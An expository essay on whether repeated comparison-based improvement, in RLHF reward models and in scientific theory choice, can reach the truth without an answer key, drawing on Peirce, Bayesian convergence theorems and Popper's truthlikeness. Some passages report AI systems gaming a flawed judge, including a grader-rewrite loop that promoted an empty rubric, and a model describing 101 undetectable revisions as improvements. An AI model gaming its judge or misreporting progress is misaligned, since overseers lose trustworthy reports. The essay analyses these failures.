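# Can repeated relative improvement reach the truth without an answer key?

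## Repeated comparison without an answer key, and where it can end

In improvement by comparison, a new version of something replaces the old one whenever a judge prefers it. Scientific communities choose between rival theories partly in this way, and AI companies do something similar when they train a language model on judgements about which of its answers is better. The process can run for a long time without anyone knowing the right answer. Philosophers, historians of science and AI researchers disagree about whether it still tends towards the truth.

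People who work on measurement standards illustrate the difficulty with a parable, which Isaac (2022) tells in *Escape from Zanzibar*. A tourist in Zanzibar asks a retired ship's captain how he knows his noon gun is on time, and the captain says he sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The tourist then asks the watchmaker how he knows the clock is right, and the watchmaker says he sets it by the captain's gun.

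The arrangement is useful because the two men can agree to meet at two o'clock and both turn up. But their agreement doesn't show whether either timepiece matches the sun. If the watch and clock both lose a minute a day, the gun goes off a minute later each day, and the watchmaker's clock still reads noon when he hears it. After 360 days, the noon gun goes off at six in the evening. A disagreement wouldn't show which timepiece was wrong either. If the gun went off when the clock read 12:08, the watchmaker could set the clock back to 12:00, split the difference at 12:04, or conclude that the captain's timing is unreliable. Isaac uses "Zanzibar" as a general name for measurements that agree with one another but no longer match the thing they measure.

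### The loop and the oracle

The captain and the watchmaker only copy each other, but the processes discussed here also involve selection. Each round begins with a current version, which may be a theory, an instrument, a set of instructions or an AI model. Someone or something proposes a candidate, and a judge compares the two. If the judge prefers the candidate, it becomes the current version. The judge can be a person, a scientific community, an instrument or an AI model. It judges only which of the two is better, not how good either one is.

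An oracle, or answer key, is a source of correct answers that does not depend on the process it is checking. The clearest example is a proof checker, a program that verifies that each line of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier lines. Given two faulty proofs, a comparative judge still picks one as better, whereas a proof checker rejects both. Repeated improvement can also stop once a proof passes the checker, because that proof needs no further revision.

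A proof checker doesn't show which failed proofs are closer to correct. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes proof search as a problem in which every candidate scores either 0 or 1, and observes that yes-or-no checks are often too sparse to guide a search. A proof with one small gap and a page of nonsense both score 0. A comparative judge can at least rank the proof with the gap higher, which is a large part of why people use comparisons.

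### How developers train a language model on comparisons

A language model is a program that continues a text. Developers begin by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the classic form of later training into three steps. First, developers train the model on example answers. Second, they collect judgments of which of two answers is better and train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Third, they adjust the language model so that it more often produces answers that the reward model scores highly.

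Each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, an answer the judge chose and an answer the judge rejected. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. For example, if a model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408, it might offer 418 with its working or 300 without any, and a sensible judge would choose 418. The method relies on the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In some domains, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, developers do have an answer key and can reward correctness directly.

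The judge may be a human labeler, the model in training, or another language model that is given the prompt and both answers and told to name the better one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a model that writes several answers to each instruction and ranks them itself, with the best and worst becoming a new training pair. The judge does better when it also sees a reference answer, which serves as a partial answer key.

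To turn a pile of verdicts into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer i has a score s_i, and the probability that answer i beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of 7 could belong to an excellent answer or to the best of several bad ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

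The formula also assumes that all answers lie on a single scale from worse to better. But in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert notes that human preferences drift and can be intransitive. If a judge prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. A loop that follows them will keep cycling through the same three answers, even though each new answer beats the previous one.

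### A biased judge, worked through

A small numerical model shows how a flawed judge affects the loop. Let each possible answer be a point x on a line, with true quality −(x − 10)². The best answer is x = 10, and quality falls on both sides. For example, x could be how confident an answer sounds, since an answer can be too timid or too sure of itself. The judge's score is the true quality plus a bias of 4x, which gives extra credit for each unit of confidence. Biases like this are fairly common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer, and Lambert lists length, flattery and the opening words of an answer among the things that sway a judge.

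The loop starts at x = 0. In each round, the candidates are the points one unit to either side of the current answer, and a candidate replaces that answer if the judge scores it higher.

| x | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 5 | −25 | −5 |
| 9 | −1 | 35 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 11 | −1 | 43 |
| 12 | −4 | 44 |
| 13 | −9 | 43 |

For the first ten steps, the judge is right about the direction, and the answer improves until it is perfect at x = 10. But the judge scores 11 above 10 and 12 above 11, so the loop continues to 12 and stops there, because a step either way would lower the score. This final answer is worse than the one two steps earlier, though still far better than the starting one. More generally, a bias of bx moves the end point to 10 + b/2 and lowers true quality by b²/4, so halving the bias reduces that loss by three quarters.

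The loop cannot detect the judge's bias from the verdicts, however many it collects. The judge's score, −(x − 10)² + 4x, equals −(x − 12)² + 44, and the 44 doesn't affect comparisons because it is added to every answer's score. The verdicts are therefore the same as those an unbiased judge would give if the best answer were 12.

The kind of error matters more here than its size. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) gives the example of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so following it does no harm. An error does harm when it grows with whatever the process favours. The score then usually keeps rising while true quality peaks and falls, but Wahi adds that a flawed judge does not have to produce this curve. In the worked model, a loop that starts at x = 20 instead of 0 moves down to 12 and stops there, two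 units short of the best answer. True quality improves at every step, so an auditor who looked only for a decline would miss the error.

Asking the biased judge more often doesn't help either, because repetition reduces only random error. If a judge errs at random and is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent verdicts is right about 98% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the biased judge prefers 12 to 10 in 98% of comparisons, so taking the majority of 101 verdicts makes the wrong result more certain.

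Selection makes the problem worse because the loop keeps candidates that the judge overrates and discards those it underrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrote another's grading instructions. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default 3 out of 5 for everything. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the grader's own ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the empty rubric. The system had reference ratings, so an answer key does not prevent such errors if the software around it is faulty. A mechanical check that the ratings existed would have caught the error, and Wahi argues that such checks should overrule the AI judge.

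### Two other judges

If the judge chooses at random, each replacement moves the answer one unit left or right with equal probability. When the answer is at distance D from its starting point, the square of its next distance is either (D + 1)² or (D − 1)², which average to D² + 1. The mean squared distance therefore grows by 1 with each step, so the typical distance after n steps is √n, or 10 units after 100 steps and 100 units after 10,000. True quality falls by an average of 1 per step, from −100 at the start to −200 after 100 replacements. The answer will eventually reach x = 10, but there is no signal to stop there, so it moves away again.

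In the other variant, developers refit the judge each round to the latest answers. Suppose each refit sets the judge's estimate of the best answer to the latest answer, a, but leaves its old bias in place. Its score is then −(x − a)² + 4x, which is highest at x = a + 2. The original judge has a = 10, so the loop moves to 12. The next four refits move it to 14, 16, 18 and 20. At 20, true quality is back to its starting value of −100, even though the judge scored every replacement as an improvement.

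Real systems do revise their judges. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) covers designs in which a model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments to produce training data for the judge. Whether such a judge shifts toward its own answers, as in the worked model, depends on the data used to refit it. Using new human feedback is closer to leaving the 10 in place and shrinking the bias. If 4x became 2x and then x, the preferred point would move from 12 to 11 to 10.5. Even so, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence between score and quality, with smaller gains each time.

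### Four outcomes

A loop can reach the truth, or it can settle on a stable error, like the answer at 12. It can also stall before it reaches either the truth or the point that the judge ranks highest. Or it can drift, changing indefinitely without getting closer to the truth overall.

Karlekar and colleagues report an encouraging result. They had one small language model both write and compare solutions to 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, and they combined its verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model. The search had no access to the correct options, which the researchers used only as a hidden check on the result. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% within ten generations of candidates and later reached 94%. The researchers asked for each verdict twice, with the solutions in swapped order, and discarded the pairs on which the model contradicted itself. This removes one kind of noise but not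 a consistent preference, and they warn that the method will amplify a systematic bias, such as favoring confidence over correctness.

The loop can stall because of the judge or because of the supply of candidates. In the worked model, an unbiased judge that could detect only differences greater than 5 would stop at x = 7, because the step to 8 is worth exactly 5. If no candidate went beyond 6, the loop would end at 6 however good the judge was.

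Stall and drift can also occur together. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions and decide when to stop. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o made 101 revisions and described each as an improvement. For a sample of 20 GPT-4o revisions, Stroganov generated new answers under the old and new instructions and had the model compare them blind, in both orders. None of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was reversed. About 30% of the distinct words were new in a typical revision, but the answers had not changed in any way that the judge could detect. GPT-5.1 did worse than stall, with the judge preferring the older version in eight of 18 comparisons and the newer one in three. Anthropic's two Claude models stopped on their own in every run, usually after a few rounds. Because each model judged its own answers, these results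 show only which differences it could detect when blind, not which answers were in fact better.

The record of verdicts is generally a poor guide to which outcome has occurred. New candidates stop winning whether the process has reached the truth, reached a stable error, or stalled. Slow progress and drift both produce a long run of wins.

### What the outcome depends on

Much of the disagreement about such processes is about whether any of the data comes from the world. The captain and the watchmaker would have an independent check on the time if one of them looked at the sun or listened to a radio time signal. Optimists about science tend to think that experiments continually provide such a check, whatever scientists prefer. A loop that consists only of a model's evaluations of its own outputs has no obvious equivalent, apart from what the model learned in earlier training.

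It also matters whether the judges share their errors. In the worked model, a second judge with the opposite bias, −4x, would prefer 8. The two judges would disagree about every step between 8 and 12, a sign that something is wrong, and the average of their scores would peak at exactly 10, the correct answer. If the second judge had the same bias as the first, 4x, they would always agree, but their agreement would be no evidence that they were right. Physicists' measurements of the speed of light before 1947 agreed closely on a value that was too low, so real agreement may sometimes come from shared errors.

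Repeated comparison is also limited by the candidates available, because a judge can only choose among the answers that someone proposes. In the multiple-choice problems that Karlekar and colleagues used, one of the four options was always right, but a scientist choosing between theories has no guarantee that any of them is true. If they are all false, even perfect comparison can only identify the best of the false theories.

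The main remaining question is whether judging stays more reliable than producing. It plausibly is at the start, when candidates are poor and their faults are obvious. As candidates improve, the differences between them shrink and the judge's bias makes up more of each verdict. In the worked model, the bias adds 4 points to every step upward, while the true gain falls from 19 points for the step from 0 to 1 to 1 point for the step from 9 to 10. Experiments on AI judges test whether judging remains more reliable once a model is trained to get favorable verdicts from the judge.

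## The view that persistent inquiry corrects its own errors

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher and working scientist, argued that inquiry can reach the truth even though nobody knows the answer in advance. He claimed that a good method, if people keep applying it, corrects the mistakes it has led them into, and he didn't assume that scientists usually start out right. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, calls the tradition that grew out of this idea convergentism. It assesses a method by whether it is bound to reach the truth in the long run.

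Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who, after seeing the tide rise many times, accepts that it will rise every half-day forever. The observations don't prove this. Peirce wrote that the Greek is justified because he used a method that "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". If the tide one day fails to rise, a Greek who keeps watching will see it fail. Lin emphasizes the word "must". A method could reach the truth in the actual world by luck. Peirce wanted one that reaches the truth in every situation that the inquirer's background assumptions leave open, so that the inquirer can check the guarantee without knowing the answer.

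### Estimating a proportion

The claim works best for a simple measurement. An urn holds black and white balls, and an inquirer wants to know what share are white. She repeatedly draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back. Her estimate is the share of white balls among her draws so far.

Suppose the true share is one third. After four draws she can't be exactly right, because four draws can only give 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Peirce calculated that she will get 1/4 in 32 cases out of 81, and 1/2 in 24. For larger samples, Peirce used a standard formula. If p is the true share and s the number of draws, the error is below 0.477√(2p(1 − p)/s) half the time and below 1.821√(2p(1 − p)/s) 99 times out of 100. For an urn that is one third white, this gives:

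| Draws | Half the time, error below | 99% of the time, error below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 12.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 0.12 points |

The inquirer never has to look inside the urn, and she can recover from a bad start. If her first ten draws all come up white, which happens about once in 59,000 tries, her estimate is 100%. If one third of her later draws are white, the estimate falls to 40% after 100 draws, 34% after 1,000 and 33.4% after 10,000. She never identifies the unlucky draws, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as she collects more.

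Statisticians call this property consistency. For any margin of error and any probability short of certainty, the estimate from any large enough sample has at least that probability of falling within that margin of the truth. Lin notes that Peirce used this standard in 1878, that the statistician Ronald Fisher popularized it in 1925, and that many statisticians now treat it as a minimum requirement for a method.

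The guarantee depends on how the inquirer draws. If the white balls are slightly larger, so that she picks any given white ball twice as often as any given black one, half of her draws will be white. Her estimate will converge on 50%, and the calculated margin will shrink just as before, until she is almost certain of a figure that is wrong by 17 points. More draws reduce the error due to chance but don't correct the bias in how she picks, just as repeated verdicts didn't correct the biased judge's error.

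### Truth as the limit of inquiry

Peirce extended the idea from urns to all of science. He wrote that people who measure the speed of light by different methods may disagree at first, but their results will move closer together as they refine their methods. For Peirce, the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates is "fated" to agree in the end. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg, 2014) repeats Peirce's comparison with calculating π, where each further decimal place brings the result closer to a number that no finite string of decimals equals.

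If truth meant whatever inquiry ends up with, inquiry would trivially reach the truth. Lin therefore keeps Peirce's defence of methods separate from this account of truth, and adds that Peirce probably held a realist view of truth. Legg reads the account as an expectation that further inquiry won't overturn a true belief.

Bertrand Russell asked what grounds anyone has for expecting convergence, and whether the expectation was a generalization from history or plain optimism. By 1908 Peirce no longer called it infallibly true that inquiry would settle every question. On Legg's reading, he had come to treat convergence as a hope that makes sense of inquiring. Peirce also warned against declaring any question hopeless. The philosopher Auguste Comte had said that nobody could ever discover the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before the spectroscope made it discoverable. His mistake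 is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that the search will succeed.

Calculating π also differs from scientific inquiry because it requires no observations and shows at every stage how large the remaining error can be. Archimedes bounded π using two polygons, one inside a circle and one outside it. With six sides each, they place π between 3 and 3.47. With 96 sides, they narrow the range to between 3.141 and 3.143. A scientist with a series of improving theories usually has no second series that approaches the truth from the other side.

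### A wager instead of a promise

A later version of the argument doesn't promise success. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify inferring the future from the past, because logic doesn't guarantee such inferences and pointing to their past success assumes what is in question. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted both points but replied that Hume had asked for too much. If a doctor knows that only an operation could save a patient, the patient has reason enough to have it, even if the doctor doesn't know whether it will work.

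Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find the limit of a frequency. Suppose the inquirer goes on drawing balls forever. The share of white balls has the limit p if, for any margin, however small, the observed share eventually stays within that margin of p. The straight rule uses the observed share as the estimate of p, so if the limit exists, the estimates must converge to it by definition. If there is no limit, no rule can find one, so the inquirer loses nothing by using the straight rule.

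The argument is sound, but it supports far too many rules. An inquirer could add a correction to the observed share, and as long as the correction shrinks to zero, the estimates will have the same limit. She could even answer "90%" for the first million draws, regardless of the results, and use the observed share after that. Reichenbach admitted that such rivals exist, but he preferred the straight rule because it carries the smallest risk, and he thought the choice mattered little since all the rules agree in the limit. But people have to act after finitely many draws, when the rules can still give any answers at all. None of the rules shows when its estimate is close to the limit, since every finite run of draws is compatible with every possible limit.

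Wesley Salmon, in *On Vindicating Induction*, tried to eliminate the rivals to the straight rule. Estimates for white and black have to add up to 100%, which excludes a rule that adds ten points to both. Salmon also required a rule to give the same answer whatever vocabulary the inquirer uses to describe the data, and argued that the rivals lead to contradictions under these conditions. He then had to restrict the vocabulary so that the straight rule would not lead to contradictions too. Even if this succeeds in picking out one rule, the inquirer still does not know when that rule can be trusted.

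Brian Skyrms found another gap, described in *Epistemologies and Apologies* (1986). If spinning a whiskey bottle somehow produced accurate predictions, someone reasoning inductively would eventually notice and predict that the bottle would keep working. That would be one success for induction, in choosing a method, but it wouldn't show that induction itself can make the predictions the bottle produces.

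### Certain answers and answers in the limit

Formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s, makes Peirce's "must" precise. Learning theorists take a particular question, list the possible answers and possible observations, and work out whether any method is sure to succeed. They don't aim to find one correct method for all of science, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains.

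An inquirer can answer some questions with certainty. Suppose an ornithologist asks whether at least one of the first 100 ravens she examines isn't black. If raven 37 is white, she can answer yes immediately. If all 100 are black, she can answer no. She needs at most 100 observations, and she knows when she has finished.

Suppose an ornithologist tests the claim that all ravens are black by observing ravens indefinitely. She answers yes until she sees an exception, and no from then on. If the first exception is raven 5,000, she gives the wrong answer 4,999 times, then gives the right one forever and knows it is right. If there is no exception, she is right from the beginning but can never be certain of it. In both cases she settles on the truth after finitely many observations, so learning theorists say that her method decides the question in the limit. In William James's phrase, which the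 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, "no bell tolls" when inquiry has found the answer.

A policy of keeping each theory until observation refutes it can fail to reach the truth. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations refutes either claim, because an inquirer can always treat the swans that don't fit as exceptions. She does better to switch claims whenever more than 70% of the swans she has seen count against her current claim. If she sees 300 white swans and then only black ones, she will switch to the second claim at the 701st black swan and never switch back. An inquirer who held the first claim until it was refuted would never give it up, even though it is false.

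According to a theorem, inquirers have a reliable method for deciding a question in the limit exactly when each possible answer is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". The claim that only finitely many swans are black meets this condition, because it means that at most one is black, or at most two, or at most three, and so on. Other questions cannot be decided however long people study them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that some possible designs of the human mind would produce the same responses in both healthy and brain-damaged people. No amount of evidence of that kind could distinguish those designs.

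### Convergence for degrees of belief

Scientists rarely just accept or reject a hypothesis. In the Bayesian account, an inquirer starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called her prior, and revises it by the rules of probability as data come in. Suppose she is sure that the urn is either one third or one half white, and gives one third only a 1% chance. If 30 of her first 90 draws are white, the probability of one third rises to 62%. If 60 of her first 180 are white, it reaches 99.6%.

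Joseph Doob proved a general theorem of this kind in 1949, and Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended it in 1982 to hypotheses stated in a rich formal language. The theorem concerns hypotheses that the whole infinite sequence of data would settle. As an inquirer sees more of the sequence, her probability for such a hypothesis approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences to which her own prior gives probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart call this set the failure set in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019).

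According to *Deceptive Credences* (2020), the theorem assumes that the inquirer's prior (her starting beliefs) is not extreme and is countably additive. Countable additivity means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. The first condition is easy to break. If she gives the true share of one third a probability of zero, no data can raise that probability. If she considers only one half and three quarters, the draws will make her more and more certain that half the balls are white.

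Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, turned the theorem into an objection. For any Bayesian inquirer, there is a large infinite family of data sequences on which her beliefs never converge to the truth. In the swan example, suppose she gives positive probability to every sequence that ends in only black swans or only white ones. A trickster shows her black swans until she is 90% sure that the white ones have run out, then white swans until she is 90% sure that the black ones have, and so on forever. Her beliefs never converge, even though her prior made her certain that they would.

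Belot shows that, for inquirers who are open-minded in a certain sense, sequences like the trickster's, on which they fail, are typical by a topological measure of size that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. Roughly, whatever data have come in so far, the sequence can still continue in a way that upsets the inquirer's beliefs again.

Several philosophers have answered Belot. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Bayesians who give up countable additivity may doubt their own eventual success. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears for large but finite sets of data, which are the only kind anyone has. *Pride and Probability* identifies classes of problems in which convergence is typical even in the topological sense, but also proves that sufficiently complex classes contain problems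 in which it isn't. These replies make the objection less general, but the "probability 1" in the theorem is still the inquirer's own. The theorem shows that a coherent Bayesian expects to find the truth, but that expectation comes from her prior, so it can't be independent evidence that the prior was good.

### From proportions to theories

The philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) made the best-known charge against Peirce in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*. Laudan argued that earlier writers had claimed that science corrects its theories, while Peirce proved only the much smaller claim that repeated sampling corrects an estimate of a quantity, and treated this as proof of the larger one.

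The two cases differ because the draws that show the inquirer's estimate is too high also give her a better one. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with a theory or with the assumptions around it, but it doesn't supply another theory. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory implied. Better observations confirmed the discrepancy and measured it more precisely, but sampling Mercury's position more often would not have produced a new theory. Astronomers had no successful replacement until Einstein's general relativity in 1915.

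Laudan separates a strong thesis, that science has a way of finding a theory closer to the truth than the one it has refuted, from a weaker one, that scientists can at least tell whether a proposed replacement is closer. The weaker thesis amounts to the claim that science has a reliable comparative judge, and the urn example doesn't establish even that. W. V. Quine objected that "nearer than" is defined for numbers and not for theories. Legg replies that scientists routinely compare theories by asking which one makes successful new predictions. The Copernican theory wrongly implied that Mercury and Venus should visibly change size during the year, yet astronomers increasingly accepted it because its true predictions were so novel. This gives "nearer" a usable meaning if predictive success is a sign of truth, which critics of scientific realism deny.

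Mayo (2005), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, defends Peirce by reinterpreting error correction. On this reading, scientific methods correct errors because scientists can design tests that would very probably expose a particular error if it were present. Mayo does not read Peirce as promising a mechanical way to turn refuted theories into better ones. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced worse agreement had the hypothesis been false.

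For example, suppose the hypothesis is that fewer than half the balls in an urn are white, and 4 out of 10 draws are white. The hypothesis has passed only a weak test, because an urn that was exactly half white would give four or fewer white draws 38% of the time. If 40 out of 100 draws are white, the evidence is much stronger, because a half-white urn would give 40 or fewer only 3% of the time. The weakest support comes from what Peirce called the "pooh-pooh argument", which accepts a claim merely because nobody has yet found evidence against it.

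Mayo's account fits much of what experimenters do, and it explains why ten careless confirmations can be worth less than one demanding test. But it answers Laudan partly by giving up the strong thesis. A test that is severe against one error can miss another. The 3% figure was calculated for random draws, so it would be wrong for the inquirer whose hand favors white balls. Experimenters can protect themselves against biases they have thought of, for instance by assigning patients to treatments at random, as in Mayo's example of a hormone replacement therapy trial.

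Lin responds to a different objection, raised by Rudolf Carnap in 1945, that guarantees about the long run place no limits on what people may believe now. Lin argues that inquirers should meet the highest standard achievable for their problem. Ideally, a method would always be right after a known number of observations, but no method can guarantee that for the claim that all ravens are black. Eventual convergence is achievable, and so is convergence with stability, which means the method never abandons the truth once it has it.

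Stability restricts what an inquirer may conclude in the short run. Suppose an ornithologist has seen only black ravens and concludes that some raven isn't black. If she keeps seeing black ravens, she must eventually switch to saying that all ravens are black, or she will fail in the world where that is true. But if a white raven turns up after she switches, she will have given up a correct answer, which violates stability. The standard therefore rules out this perverse inference for any method, even after a single raven.

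This improves on Reichenbach's argument, which allowed a million absurd estimates. Related results favor simple hypotheses in some curve-fitting problems, which are closer to theory choice than counting balls is. But they still require someone to list the candidates beforehand, so they don't help with Mercury, where for decades the right candidate wasn't on anyone's list. Lin also states explicitly that the raven result depends on assuming that either all ravens are black or an inquirer who kept looking would eventually see an exception.

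### When the inquirer makes the data

As that assumption suggests, all these arguments suppose that the inquirer decides where to look but that her opinions don't determine what she sees. Her last estimate doesn't change the contents of Peirce's urn, and the ornithologist's guess doesn't change the color of the next raven. A Bayesian's prior affects how she interprets the data, but she can learn about the world only from data that her prior didn't determine. A severe test must be able to produce results that count against the hypothesis, whatever the tester believes.

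A variant called Pólya's urn starts with one white ball and two black ones. After each draw, the inquirer puts the ball back and adds another of the same color, so her past draws affect later ones. The share of white balls still converges with probability 1, and the straight rule still finds the limit. But the limit differs from run to run and depends heavily on the first few draws. Only about 13% of runs settle within five percentage points of the original one third, and a quarter settle above one half.

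The inquirer can't detect this from her draws. In any single run, they have the same statistical pattern as draws from an ordinary urn whose fixed share equals the limit. Mayo's tests would pass the wrong figure with high calculated severity, because it correctly describes the sequence and is wrong only about the urn's starting contents. The inquirer could estimate the starting share of one third by averaging the limits of many separate runs, but not by drawing more within one run.

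Bias also does more damage in Pólya's urn. When the inquirer was twice as likely to pick each white ball as each black one, her estimate in the ordinary urn settled at 50%. In Pólya's urn, the same bias drives the share of white balls to 100%, because every extra white draw adds another white ball. A language model trained only on outputs it has produced and selected is in a similar position if nothing outside the loop limits its preferences.

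An inquirer can correct some errors without outside data. Archimedes needed no measurements to approximate π with polygons, because geometry proves that π lies between the bounds they give. With a proof like that, an inquirer can improve an answer alone and know how close she has come. On other questions, she can still average out random slips and look for contradictions among her own claims, but a contradiction doesn't show which claim is wrong.

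## The view that later theories are closer to the truth

Archimedes could say how close he was to π because the distance between two numbers is their difference. Theories have no such obvious distance, which was Quine's objection to Peirce. Many philosophers of science still need a distance between theories, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) traces the need to three beliefs. Realists believe that inquiry aims at the truth. Optimists believe that inquiry has made progress toward that aim. Fallibilists believe that today's theories are probably false and that other false theories will replace them. Anyone who accepts all three has to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Otherwise, if Einstein's mechanics also turns out to be false, physicists made no progress toward the truth when they replaced Newton's mechanics with it.

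Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is closeness to the whole truth about a subject, so it depends on both accuracy and information. The idea seems unproblematic in simple cases. The solar system has eight planets, so "nine planets" and "nine billion planets" are both false, but the first is much closer to the truth. Among true statements, "between seven and nine planets" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more planets" because it gives more information. Truthlikeness is different from probability, since "zero or more planets" is certain to be true but tells us almost nothing.

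### Popper's definition and why it fails

Karl Popper argued that scientists make progress by refuting theories. On that view alone, all they ever learn is that they have missed again. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he therefore tried to define what it means for one theory to miss by less. His definition uses everything that follows logically from a theory. Even a false theory has some true consequences: "there are nine planets" implies that there are more than five. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if it meets three conditions:

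1. Every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A.
2. Every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B.
3. A has a true consequence that B lacks, or B has a false consequence that A lacks.

In other words, A is right wherever B is right, contains no error that B doesn't, and is better than B in at least one respect. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that a false theory cannot meet these conditions. Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, notes that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted result in 1970 but hadn't published it.

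A weather forecast shows how the proof works. Suppose the day is hot, rainy and windy. Forecast A is "hot, rainy and still", and forecast B is "cold, dry and still". A has one error and B has three, so A ought to be closer to the truth.

A has a true consequence that B lacks, "it is hot". Because A is false, it also has a false consequence, "it is still". Together these give "it is hot and still", which is false and follows from A. It doesn't follow from B, because if it did, "it is hot" would too. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, which breaks the second condition.

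The first condition fails too. B has the false consequence "it is cold", which A lacks. The statement "if it is still, it is cold" is true because the day isn't still, and logicians count an if-then statement as false only when the first part is true and the second part false. The statement follows from B, which implies that the day is cold whether or not it is still. It doesn't follow from A, because A implies that the day is still and would then also imply that it is cold. Therefore B has a true consequence that A lacks.

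*Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a general proof that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other theory, even a tautology such as "either it is raining or it isn't". Let A be a false theory, B any other theory, and f any false consequence of A. If A has a true consequence a that B lacks, then "a and f" is a false consequence of A that B also lacks. If B has a false consequence g that A lacks, then "if f then g" is a true consequence of B that A lacks. Each advantage A has over B therefore brings a disadvantage, which Popper's definition does not allow.

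Counting a forecast's true and false consequences doesn't show how close it is to the truth either. Three yes-or-no facts allow eight possible kinds of day, and 256 statements that differ in which of those kinds they allow. Every false forecast that covers all three facts has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones, whether it gets one fact wrong or all three.

Popper was tempted to compare only the true consequences of theories, which would let anyone improve a false theory by adding any claim to it. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", since it has all the same true consequences and more. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually replied that the idea didn't need a precise definition. Johansson's *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (2016) quotes his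 reason for keeping it, which is that scientists sometimes want to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is a better approximation than Newton's. Scientists do want to say this, but the usefulness of the phrase isn't enough to show that it makes sense, because Popper's definition also looked like common sense and no false theory could satisfy it.

### Likeness between possible states of affairs

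Tichý and Risto Hilpinen suggested comparing the situations that a theory allows with the actual one, instead of counting the theory's consequences. In the weather example, the distance between two possible days is the number of facts on which they differ. The actual day is hot, rainy and windy, so a cold, rainy and windy day is at distance 1 from it, and a cold, dry and still day is at distance 3.

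A less complete statement allows several possible days, and one simple rule averages their distances.

| Statement | Distances of the days it allows | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 1 | 1 |
| Hot or not hot | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Cold | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Cold and dry | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 3 |

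This avoids both of Popper's problems. Some false statements are closer to the truth than others, and "hot, rainy and still", though false, is closer than a statement that rules nothing out. Adding claims to a false theory can move it closer to the truth or further away, depending on whether the added claims are accurate.

Averaging also gives odd results. "Hot or dry" is true and more informative than "hot, dry or windy", but its average distance from the truth is 1.5, while the weaker statement's is 1.43. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a measure that always puts the more informative of two true statements closer to the truth, but it also puts "cold, dry and still" closer than "cold and dry", although the added claim is false. Philosophers haven't agreed on one measure. Scientific theories also describe far more than three facts, and there is no obvious way to measure distances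 between infinitely complex worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extending the likeness approach to first-order and higher-order frameworks*.

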